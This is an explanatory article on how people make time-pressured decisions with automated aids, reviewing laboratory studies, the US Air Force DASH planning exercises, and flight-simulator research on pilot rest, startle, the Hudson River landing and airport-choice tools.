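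This probability is more useful than an average to a supervisor of automation, because it reflects how often responses take longer than the time available. But it is very sensitive to the median response time, which often comes from expert judgement. If the median were 40 seconds instead of 32, the probability would be almost 0.02, nearly seven times as high. Choosing the wrong type of task can change the result by a factor of up to 100. The curve also leaves out wrong responses, so a crew that misread the alarm and promptly shut off the wrong pump would count as having responded in time.

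## Laboratory experiments on automated advice under time pressure

In a laboratory experiment on automated advice, researchers set the deadline and decide beforehand which advice will be wrong. They can therefore score every decision for speed and accuracy, including decisions to accept the advice. Many of these tasks have only two answers, such as "weapon" or "no weapon" in an X-ray image of a suitcase.

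With two possible answers, overriding wrong advice always gives a right answer, and overriding right advice always gives a wrong one. It follows that

accuracy with the aid = accuracy of the aid alone + share of good overrides − share of bad overrides

People working with a highly reliable aid often end up less accurate than the aid alone. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person overrides it 12 times, 4 times when it was wrong and 8 times when it was right. The person gets 86 cases right, but would have gotten 90 right by always accepting the aid's advice. Several experiments have tested whether a deadline changes this pattern.

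### Baggage screening and face matching

Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that a deadline can improve people's performance with an automated aid. According to a follow-up study, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they complied more, and their performance equalled or exceeded the aid's. Discouraging overrides will raise accuracy if most of them are wrong, but with an aid that is often wrong, a deadline would also discourage correct overrides.

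Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey used simulated baggage screening in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*. Participants inspected X-ray images alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. Each person had 9 seconds to inspect some images and 4.5 seconds for others. In one experiment, the aid gave advice before the person inspected the image. In the other, it gave advice afterwards, and the person then made a final decision.

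Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when people saw its advice after inspecting the image themselves. Even then, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Perhaps people who have already formed an opinion can quickly compare it with the advice, whereas people who see the advice first still have to search the image to check it.

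In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop and colleagues compared showing the AI's advice first, showing it second, and mixing the two orders. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster than those in the other two conditions. Showing advice second, which protected accuracy in baggage screening, was therefore slower here, although the two studies used different tasks.

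Swaroop and colleagues also found that overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong advice, rose marginally under time pressure when the advice came second. They discuss earlier work by Cao and colleagues, which also presented the advice second, and suggest that the result depends on how rushed people are in each phase of the decision. People who are rushed in the first phase form only a weak opinion of their own, while a rushed second phase leaves little time to compare that opinion with the advice.

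They also found that participants who had worked under time pressure performed similarly after the pressure was removed, which affects how to interpret many of these experiments. Rieger and Manzey, for example, gave the same people both time limits. If habits from the 4.5-second images carried over to the 9-second ones, their experiment would have understated the effect of the shorter limit.

A user who only matches the aid's accuracy still does worse than the ideal user described with the efficiency formulas, whose accuracy depends on the deadline. Suppose unaided screeners are right 85 percent of the time when they have 9 seconds and 75 percent when they have 4.5, and an aid that reports the strength of its evidence is right 90 percent of the time. If the screeners' errors are independent of the aid's and neither is biased towards one answer, the ideal user is right 95 percent of the time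 with 9 seconds and 93 percent with 4.5.

A screener who always followed the aid without looking at the image would be right 90 percent of the time under both time limits. Halving the time would still raise the screener's efficiency from 60 to 78 percent, because an ideal user's own judgement would add less to the aid's advice. An efficiency score may therefore improve under time pressure only because the person's own judgement has become less useful.

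People gain less from complying with a less reliable aid. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* used a moderately reliable aid. Under high time pressure, people responded faster but detected fewer targets, and the aid did not make the pressure beneficial. According to the study, such an aid can make people who have already mastered the task perform worse than they would alone.

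Similar questions arise at passport control, where officers compare a traveller's face with a photograph. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely more on automated face recognition when they are hurried. It also reviews how much time people need without help. With no deadline, the average participant answers in 5 to 6 seconds. In one earlier experiment, accuracy was about 60 percent when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds, and near 90 percent when they appeared for 2 seconds or without a limit. In another, both professional facial examiners and novices did worse with 2 seconds than with 30.

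The same deadline can therefore be harmless in one version of a task and damaging in another, probably because the images differ in difficulty. Difficulty also affects how much an aid helps. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, aids raised processing efficiency more on difficult shapes than on easy ones. The gain was less apparent when aids of different reliability appeared in random order, which suggests that people need steady experience with one aid to learn how much to trust it.

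### Drivers answering an automated car's suggestions

In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to weight drivers' decisions by what was at stake, whereas researchers studying baggage screening usually count all errors equally. They asked 315 people in China to rate outcomes from −10 to 10 in three situations: avoiding a possible collision at an intersection, overtaking a slow car, and choosing a route.

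On average, people gave 5.57 to avoiding another car when avoidance was needed and 0.25 to avoiding needlessly. They gave 2.77 to driving on when the way was clear and −3.96 to driving on when it was not. If the automated car suggests driving on, and the suggestion is right with probability *p*, the expected gains are

avoid anyway: 0.25*p* + 5.57(1 − *p*)

drive on: 2.77*p* − 3.96(1 − *p*)

At 90 percent accuracy, driving on is worth 2.10 and avoiding is worth 0.78, so the driver should follow the suggestion. At 60 percent, driving on is worth 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38. The two options are worth the same at about 79 percent. Zhang and colleagues compare the total gains from people's actual choices with the total from the best choices.

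In the second experiment, 54 people used a desktop driving simulator. A voice announced that the car's accuracy was 60, 90 or 99 percent, and the car drove itself for 15 to 60 seconds before the voice described the situation and made a suggestion. Participants answered by pressing one of two keys, with no time limit. They took 3.5 seconds on average, and their total gain was 15.4 percent below the best possible.

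In the third experiment, another 54 people made 36 decisions each, with time limits of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds and an announced accuracy of 90 percent. The shortfall grew from 24.4 percent with 2.5 seconds to 38.4 percent with 1.5 and 48.8 percent with 0.5. Hurried participants followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task, and chose the cautious option more often when overtaking or picking a route. One participant described having "no time to think but to press what I hear".

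The comparison between the three limits is fairly convincing, because the same people worked under all of them in random order. The comparison with unlimited time is weaker, because it involves different people and a mixture of accuracy levels. Participants could also exceed the limits, since the simulator moved on only after they had answered. Under the half-second limit, answers took an average of 0.45 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.28, so some must have come late.

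Zhang and colleagues conclude that people decide well when they have more than 3.5 seconds, but they count that time from the end of the spoken suggestion in one passage and from the takeover request in another. If the 3.5 seconds includes listening to the suggestion, people needed less than 3.5 seconds to decide after hearing it.

Participants were told that the car was right 90 percent of the time, but its suggestions were right only half the time, because the researchers gave each pair of matching trials one right and one wrong outcome. Participants could not discover this because the simulator never showed the result of a decision. The ratings imply that a driver should always avoid the other car, whatever the suggestion, if the accuracy is 50 percent, but should follow the car's suggestions in all three situations if it is 90 percent. Zhang and colleagues treat the increased following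 of suggestions in the collision task as a sign of irrational behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with their own ratings.

The score also measures what people say they prefer, which may differ from what is safe. Participants gave +0.55 to overtaking against the car's advice and −2.74 to staying behind against its advice. A safety engineer would probably score staying behind higher, because of the two choices only overtaking can cause a crash.

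Zhang and colleagues then tried to improve hurried decisions with a warning of three short beeps. Eight people achieved 79 percent of the best possible gain when the beeps sounded only in situations where earlier participants had done badly, 40.5 percent when they sounded every time, and 29 percent without them. But the share of correct decisions was only 4.3 percent higher with selective beeps than with constant ones. Each person made 12 decisions under each arrangement, so either difference could easily change in a larger test.

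### Reaction, response and recovery in a control room

Drivers in that experiment ended each trial with a single key press, but control-room operators have to act several times and then wait to see whether the plant settles. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, simulated a formaldehyde plant and gave participants three faults to handle, in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand before the pressure fell too far. The time available depended on the physical process rather than a countdown.

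All participants had written procedures on screen. One group also had a suggestion box. It used a probabilistic model to identify the likely cause of a fault, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, to recommend an exact control setting. Abbas and colleagues report 47 participants in total, but the two groups they describe, of 23 and 25, add up to 48.

The researchers recorded three durations. Reaction time runs until the participant's first control action, response time until the last control action in the relevant part of the plant, and recovery time until the critical alarm has cleared. A participant who quickly makes a wrong adjustment and then spends five minutes correcting it would have a short reaction time but long response and recovery times.

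All three times were shorter with the suggestion box, and accuracy was higher. Participants with the box also had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But the two groups recovered the plant about equally often and had similar consequences, such as shutdowns and overheating. The group with the box scored lower on situation awareness and overall performance.

Operators with the suggestion box may have reacted faster partly because it could identify a developing fault before the alarm sounded, letting them start their diagnosis sooner. Their short reaction times would then reflect the early warning more than quick decisions. The warning is still useful to a plant, but the reaction times would show little about how well people judge suggestions.

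The accuracy measure also favours the box. Abbas and colleagues defined accuracy as closeness to the control setting in the operating manual. The box recommended a specific setting, so participants could score higher by copying it without understanding the fault. Eye tracking showed that participants with the box looked at its suggestions more than at the procedures while the critical alarm was active. Some checked both, and others relied on only one.

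The lower overall performance is difficult to interpret. Abbas and colleagues define it in one place by recovery time, which was better with the suggestions, and in another by how correctly the participant stabilised the whole system. If they used the second definition, the suggestions helped participants clear an alarm quickly but left the rest of the plant in a somewhat worse state. They also noted that participants found the recommendations hard to follow when many alarms arrived together, which is when control room operators would most need help.

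Other control-room experiments have found a clearer benefit. Abbas and colleagues describe one in which 32 graduate students used a system that helped them identify the right procedure for a fault in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25 percent. Choosing a procedure is a narrower task than stabilising a plant, and less can go wrong after the choice.

### The US Air Force's DASH exercises

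The US Air Force has made much larger claims about speed. In 2025 it ran three exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software teams built planning tools and tested them in simulated combat. According to widely reported results from DASH 3, machines made recommendations up to 90 percent faster than people, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. Human crews took about 19 minutes and produced viable plans 48 percent of the time.

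The three exercises reported different kinds of time:

| Exercise | Task | Reported times | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Find possible actions against a target | People with tools decided in a seventh of the time they took without them | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Tool alone: 10 plans in about 8 seconds. People alone: 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Some machine plans not viable |
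| DASH 3 | Build a full course of action | Tool alone: under 1 minute. People alone: about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

Only the DASH 1 figure describes people working with a tool. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the crews first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then similar scenarios with the new software. This comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment, but every crew used the new software second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

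*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, from the U.S. Department of War, says the DASH 2 experiment compared people working alone with people working with machines, but the times it gives are for machine recommendations. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department said the software's accuracy was on par with human performance, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the validity of recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

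Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the tools in DASH 2 produced each plan 400 times as fast as people did. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme, told reporters that not all the machine plans were viable and that a person would still have to check them. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A reviewer who had not checked the weather could miss such an error because the plan would look sensible.

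Checking the plans removes much of the speed advantage. If a person needs one minute to check each of the ten plans, the whole batch takes 10 minutes and 8 seconds, or about 61 seconds per plan. People working alone took 320 seconds per plan, so the advantage falls from 400 times to about 5 times. The one-minute figure is hypothetical, but any realistic checking time would make up most of the total, since generating a plan takes less than a second.

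*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, as applying the 90 percent figure for DASH 3 to "machine-generated recommendations". The measured interval was therefore the time the software needed to generate options, and excluded the time a crew needed to read a plan, find its faults and approve it. The percentage also only roughly matches the other figures, because a plan in under a minute would take at least 95 percent less time than one in 19 minutes.

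It is less clear who judged the plans. Henley writes only that the human options were "considered viable and tactically valid", while Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* attributes the evaluation to the Air Force. Neither account names the judges, gives their criteria or explains whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Henley also works in public affairs for the wing that helped run the exercise, so the published numbers come from an interested party.

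Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Crews and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The tool that reached 97 percent came from a company that had cleaned and reformatted all the data beforehand. Generating a course of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

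Comparing the best of several tools with the average crew favours the tools, because the best crew presumably did better than 48 percent. But this selection alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and a tool that produces viable plans 97 percent of the time would be valuable. The figures are good evidence that the best software was better than these crews at this step, under these conditions.

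They do not measure supervision, which would require reporting how long people took to review machine plans, how many bad plans they caught and how many good ones they rejected. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans, of which 30 are not viable, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the bad plans but also rejects 10 percent of the good ones. The reviewer rejects 27 bad plans and 97 good ones. Only 3 of the 876 approved plans are bad, so the share of viable plans rises from 97 to 99.7 percent. Yet the reviewer is right in only 90 percent of cases, while someone who approved everything would be right in 97 percent. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to carry out a bad plan than to discard a good one.

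In an earlier laboratory experiment, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues measured how participants used a planning tool to match missiles to missions, and tightened the time requirements towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Recording when people use a tool and what they do with its output gives at least some evidence about the decisions they make with it.

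The Air Force's later exercises put operators closer to this role. In a combined exercise in May 2026, crews acted as "expert evaluators" of the tools' reasoning, according to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. One captain estimated that a team could complete five or six tasks with the tool in the time it had needed for one a week earlier. This estimate is encouraging, but it comes from one participant, who had also had a week of practice. Ohlund told reporters afterwards that the data analysis was still under way and described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

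In another exercise in the series, software recorded how crews performed with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes these measurements but gives no results for speed or accuracy. If the Air Force publishes those results, they could answer the question that the DASH 3 figures leave open.

### What control over deadlines and errors costs

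Laboratory researchers know the right answer to every trial, so they don't need a panel to judge it afterwards. They can also give everyone the same deadline, change one thing at a time and include enough wrong advice to estimate how often people catch it. In Zhang and colleagues' third experiment, 18 of the 36 suggestions each participant heard were wrong. If the car had made one error in 1,000 suggestions, a participant would have needed 18,000 trials to hear 18 wrong ones, which would take 200 hours at 40 seconds a trial.

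However, making errors common changes the task, because people who expect half the advice to be wrong have more reason to check all of it than people who have seen a system work correctly for months. Visual search research has also found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Laboratory catch rates are therefore likely to be too high for an operator who sees one fault a year. Telling participants that the system is 90 percent accurate, as Zhang and colleagues did, may preserve some of the trust that operators have in a real system, but a short experiment can't give participants months of experience with it.

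Many participants are also novices. Researchers often simplify tasks so that anyone can do them. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people look for target letters in a simulated medical search, a task that requires no medical training. Results from novices may exaggerate the value of an aid, because an expert needs it less and may know when to overrule it. Participants in the driving experiments had held licences for almost six years on average, but supervising an automated car was probably new to most of them. The DASH crews were professionals, though the organisers gave them problems outside their normal work. Flight simulators make it easier to test professionals on familiar decisions, such as choosing a diversion airport with AI support.

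Mistakes in the laboratory also have few consequences. Zhang and colleagues paid each participant in the timed experiment 100 yuan for taking part, and never showed anyone a crash. People with nothing at stake may guess quickly to finish sooner, which would make hurried decisions look worse than they are in real operation. The lack of danger could also make those decisions look better than they are, because Zhang and colleagues expect real danger to add anxiety and mental load, and to push drivers further from the best decision. Their experiment cannot show which effect is larger, because every participant pressed a key at a desk with no risk of a crash.

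## Flight simulator studies of pilots

A full-flight simulator reproduces the cockpit, controls and systems of one aircraft type on a moving platform. Researchers can use it to study how professional pilots deal with failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the air. Unlike many participants in laboratory experiments, the pilots do a job they already know. However, pilots are expensive and hard to recruit, and most of the studies below tested 18 to 32 of them.

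Pilots in these studies make some decisions in seconds, such as pushing the nose down in a stall, when the wings stop producing enough lift. Other decisions take many minutes, such as choosing where to land after a passenger falls ill. Researchers can usually agree on whether a pilot recovered from a stall, but several airports are often reasonable choices, which limits what researchers can measure.

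### One pilot flying while the other rests

Aircraft manufacturers have approached EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, about flights on which one pilot stays at the controls in cruise while the other rests. Large airliners currently need at least two pilots on the flight deck. EASA commissioned simulator trials of the idea, and *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine crews of two handled two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich.

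In both scenarios, the captain left the simulator and waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar while the other pilot flew alone. That pilot could press a button to recall the captain, who was back in his seat one to four minutes later. Until 15 minutes after the call, the captain could only watch, read the displays and listen to a briefing. He could not touch anything or join in any decision. This rule accounted for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

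The first scenario took place near Lisbon, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times about a passenger. After 10 minutes he felt dizzy, and after 20 he was unconscious. After 30 he had come round and a doctor was looking after him. After 35 the doctor asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile the wind at Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, rose until the airport closed. Only the pilot flying received the notice of the closure.

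Two pilots recalled the captain after the first call, two after the second, and the other five after the final one. The average recall came about 28 minutes into the run, but no pilot recalled the captain between 24 and 35 minutes, so the average is not typical of any of the nine. The choice of starting event matters even more, because the five late pilots took 25 to 28 minutes to act after the first call but at most about three minutes after the doctor's request.

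Neither group was clearly wrong. The pilots who recalled early expected their workload to rise and wanted time to go through the situation with the captain. Those who recalled late tended to give more weight to reaching the destination, and a recall interrupts a colleague's rest unnecessarily if the passenger then recovers. Pilots said afterwards that first officers would probably recall early and captains late, but the data support this weakly at best. The four early pilots averaged 7,800 flight hours and the five late ones 9,800, but the earliest recall came from a pilot who had almost finished training as a captain.

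The 15-minute rule lengthened the delay caused by a late recall. The two captains who came back after the first call were free to act before the doctor asked for a landing. The captains of the five late crews were not free to act until 15 to 18 minutes after the request, and an airliner at cruising speed covers more than 200 kilometres in that time.

The second scenario began as a flight from Munich to San Francisco entered North Atlantic airspace. After about 10 minutes, one hydraulic system overheated, setting off an amber caution and a chime. The crews' checklist listed this signal as a reason to end the rest period, and all nine pilots recalled the captain within four minutes. One pilot explained that he took slightly longer because he had deliberately dealt with the first items on the warning display before calling.

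When the captain sat down, the researchers made a second hydraulic system fail, and the crew saw a red message to land as soon as possible. The pilot flying then had to work through the checklists and start planning a diversion while the captain was supposed to sit and watch. One crew declared an emergency almost three minutes before the second failure, and another declared one nine minutes after it. The quicker crew later chose to fly to London, about an hour further than the alternatives, and the slower one went to Shannon.

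Rutten and colleagues timed the recall, the captain's return, the handover and the distress calls. Their tables give no time for the choice of airport, although they designed both scenarios to make that choice difficult.

They do report who made it. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and sit out the 15 minutes, and the crew later changed four of those choices. The crew-by-crew tables list eight first choices that match these totals:

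| Emergency | Pilot's first choice | Crew's final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Seville | Seville |
| Medical | Seville | Seville |
| Medical | Gran Canaria | Gran Canaria |
| Medical | Lisbon | Faro |
| Hydraulic | Shannon | Shannon |
| Hydraulic | Prestwick | Shannon |
| Hydraulic | Prestwick | London |
| Hydraulic | Keflavik | London |

Only the first of the four changes that Rutten and colleagues call corrections clearly corrected a mistake. Lisbon had closed, and the pilot noticed his mistake while briefing the captain. Moving from Prestwick to Shannon was an improvement because Shannon had a longer runway and better weather, but Prestwick might have worked.

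The two changes to London are more doubtful. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, even though the hydraulic failure had not affected it. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left it out as a safety margin or had forgotten it. Without it, they needed more than 3,400 metres of runway, and only London had enough. The tables, however, list London as the final choice of just two crews. The extra hour in the air was itself a risk, with two hydraulic systems gone and a message to land as soon as possible.

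Waiting for the captain also delayed decisions. One pilot kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could join the decision, and by then the British airports were further behind. A senior first officer who already wanted to start a diversion complained that "waiting for 15 minutes is a long time".

In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the rule that he should wait, for instance by calculating landing distances or joining the discussion, and the researchers let him. The pilot flying therefore often had more help than planned, and the workload ratings may be too low for a pilot with no help. The ratings also varied widely. For the period alone with the hydraulic failure, two pilots rated their mental demand at 10 out of 10 and two rated it at zero. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because a second alarm sounded.

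Rutten and colleagues describe their results as qualitative, because nine crews are too few to estimate how often what they observed would happen. No captain slept, and everyone knew that something would cut the rest period short. The crews were also under little operational pressure, whereas in service an interrupted rest can upset the plan for the remainder of a long flight, and some pilots said they would probably have waited longer before recalling a real colleague.

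The trial also had no comparison runs with both pilots on duty throughout, so it can't show how much the rest period slowed decisions or reduced their accuracy. Several participants believed that two pilots together would have chosen an airport sooner, which is plausible.

### Expected and unexpected emergencies

The A350 pilots were expecting something to go wrong, but pilots on ordinary flights rarely have such a warning. Casner, Geven and Williams tested the effect of such a warning with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots, who faced a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training. When the events came as a surprise, the pilots took longer to respond and followed the procedures less well, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress,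 startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*.

The review adds that the pilots may have been startled as well as surprised. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they see. People who are surprised have to make sense of the new situation before they can act well. Startle is a physical and emotional reaction to something sudden, loud or threatening. A slow, puzzling fault can surprise a pilot without being startling, and a thunderclap in a forecast storm can startle a pilot who expected thunder.

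Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tried to isolate the effect of surprise. They trained 20 airline pilots to recover from stalls and then gave each pilot the same stall twice. In one run, the pilots knew a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, the researchers pretended that the stall exercises were over and that the next part concerned illusions of movement. They asked the pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale down beside the throttles, and began the stall while he was looking away from the instruments. Half of the pilots did the surprise run first.

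The researchers checked whether each pilot met four criteria from the standard recovery: switching off the automatic throttle early, pushing the nose down before doing anything else, not pulling up so hard that the stall warning returned, and using the pitch trim. No pilot met more criteria when surprised than when prepared. Six met the same number, six met one fewer, three met two fewer and five met three fewer. On average, pilots met 1.35 fewer criteria when surprised.

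All 20 pilots nevertheless recovered in both runs, without a dramatic loss of height or excessive speed. Surprise therefore greatly affected how closely they followed the procedure, but not whether they recovered. The procedure still matters, because departing from it might be dangerous in a stall that is closer to the ground and harder to recover from. Some pilots also missed criteria when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues concede that the practice session was too short to make anyone fully proficient, and that full proficiency might protect pilots against the effects of surprise.

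The researchers also measured response times but interpreted them cautiously, because a pilot who has to look up from a questionnaire will react later than one who is watching the airspeed, whatever his state of mind. One pilot met all four criteria when he was prepared. In the surprise run, he first responded about six seconds after the wind began to change, and he missed two criteria. His delay includes the time he spent looking away, noticing the change and working out what was happening, which can't be separated in the log. Pilots said the distraction was realistic, however, so the combined delay may still fairly represent what happens in a cockpit.

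A more recent experiment used a second task to see how much attention pilots had left. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 professional pilots fly a simulated light twin-engined aircraft through eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, an engine failure, a blank display and a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each scenario, they rated from 1 to 5 how startled and how surprised they had been.

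Answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle rating. Surprise had no separate effect once the analysis allowed for startle and for differences between scenarios, and neither rating had a significant effect on accuracy. The work of controlling the aircraft had a larger effect. Answers during the engine failure were 0.26 seconds slower and about 25 percentage points less accurate than in a normal take-off, while the difference between the lowest and highest startle ratings corresponds to only about 0.2 seconds. The startle effect applies to the number task, which the pilots were told to neglect if the flying needed them, and not to the time they took to control the aircraft.

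The results of the two experiments by Landman's group may differ because their scenarios made different demands on pilots. The stall required pilots to replace their explanation of what was happening, while several of the later scenarios, such as the lightning strike, required no action. Chen and colleagues suggest that the surprises they used may have been too simple to need much rethinking. They also found that pilots with more flight hours slowed down less, which fits the view that practised procedures take less attention.

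Pilots in a simulator know that they are safe. David Woods, who has studied people and complex machines for over 40 years, says that they respond faster there than in comparable real events, and that a simulator response of 5 to 10 seconds might double in reality, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*. In eight real abandoned take-offs, pilots' reaction times ranged from 4.1 to 9.2 seconds and averaged 6.5. These times are long for a manoeuvre that pilots practise regularly, but without matching simulator runs they don't show how large the difference is. Such a difference would matter wherever a manufacturer assumes a response time in its safety analysis, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

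### Turning back to LaGuardia

The best-known use of simulators to judge a pilot's decision concerns US Airways flight 1549. On January 15, 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The crew landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. Investigators used simulators to examine whether the aircraft could have glided to a runway instead.

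According to NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), pilots made 20 attempts in an Airbus engineering simulator that reproduced the accident flight's weight, wind and position. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or malfunctions. In eight of the remaining 15, or 53 percent, the pilot turned towards an airport immediately and landed successfully:

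| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

These pilots knew from a full briefing that both engines would lose thrust, when it would happen and how they would respond. The NTSB states that the immediate turns did not allow for the time a crew needs to recognise a bird strike and decide what to do. To account for that time, the investigators had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning back to runway 13, and the aircraft did not reach the runway.

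One failed run would be weak evidence on its own that the delay mattered. Pilots who turned at once succeeded on runway 13 five times out of seven, so a single attempt would have failed about 29 percent of the time even if the delay had made no difference. The flight data are stronger evidence. The real aircraft descended from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 in the 40 seconds after its highest point, partly because it was regaining speed. An aircraft at 200 knots also covers almost two nautical miles in 35 seconds, and a pilot flying away from the runway has to cover that distance again on the way back.

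A realistic decision took about 35 seconds, and the time available for choosing LaGuardia was probably less, so the time-pressure ratio was probably above 1. Even with no decision time, only about half of the attempts succeeded. The runs therefore show that a pilot would have had to commit to the turn before knowing whether the engines would recover, not that the crew should have turned back.

The crew were not slow by ordinary standards. The first officer had just finished training and found the right checklist promptly, but Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet. The pilots did not have time to start the second of its three parts. The aircraft landed on the water three minutes and 13 seconds after it reached its highest point.

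The investigators also tested water landings in the simulator. The certification standard for the aircraft's structure assumed a touchdown angle of half a degree below the horizontal. In 12 usable attempts, only an Airbus test pilot using a special technique achieved a shallower angle. The other 11 attempts touched down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. The real flight touched down at 3.4 degrees, much steeper than the standard assumed, although everyone survived. The simulator results suggest that few pilots could meet the standard.

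### AI support for choosing an airport

The A350 crews asked for software that would compare airports, because weather, runway length and aircraft failures are slow to check by hand. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of such a tool with 32 professional pilots. Eight pilots used each version, and each pilot flew alone in a desktop A320 simulator with the tool on a tablet.

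All versions had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runways, flying time and fuel left on arrival. The baseline version had nothing else. The recommendation version ranked the airports once an emergency began and suggested up to three. The continuous support version let pilots use the table before anything went wrong and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow and red, but it never recommended an airport. The fourth version combined the highlights in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency. The rankings came from a scoring formula the researchers had tuned by hand.

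The pilots faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the closure of Hamburg airport an hour before they were due to land there. Decision time ran from when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode until the pilot named an airport.

| Version | Time saved against baseline, engine failure | Chose Hanover, Hamburg closure | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
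|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 s | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 99 s | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 119 s | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

In the engine failure scenario, all three kinds of help saved pilots more than a minute on average, though the evidence is weaker for recommendations alone than for the other two. The savings are uncertain because the groups were small. For the combined version, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 208 seconds. Of the 32 pilots, 30 chose Paris Charles de Gaulle.

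During the heart attack, pilots with the baseline decided about as fast as those with recommendations or continuous support, because most pilots just checked whether the nearest airport was suitable. Pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many pilots with the combined version had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while pilots who saw only the recommendation still had to check it. When Hamburg closed, there was no hurry, and decision times did not differ.

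Continuous support has an advantage in the measured decision times because they exclude the time pilots spent studying the table before the emergency. This advantage is real in an emergency, when time is scarcer than in normal flight. But studying the table took attention during normal flight, and on a long flight pilots might stop looking at it after the first few hours. The measured times also exclude the several minutes pilots spent securing the failed engine before they turned to the tool.

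In the Hamburg scenario, the tool recommended Hanover, which has good connections to Hamburg, but it did not account for air traffic, and many other flights would be heading there too. When this happened in reality, Hanover filled up. Air traffic control told pilots who asked about Hanover that the airport was running out of room. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of eight using the baseline. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time (two-sided test).

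Continuous support did not remove the problem. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was fine. Half of that group chose Hanover, although the tool had not recommended it. A highlight can therefore steer a decision much as a recommendation does, so designers need to set its threshold just as carefully.

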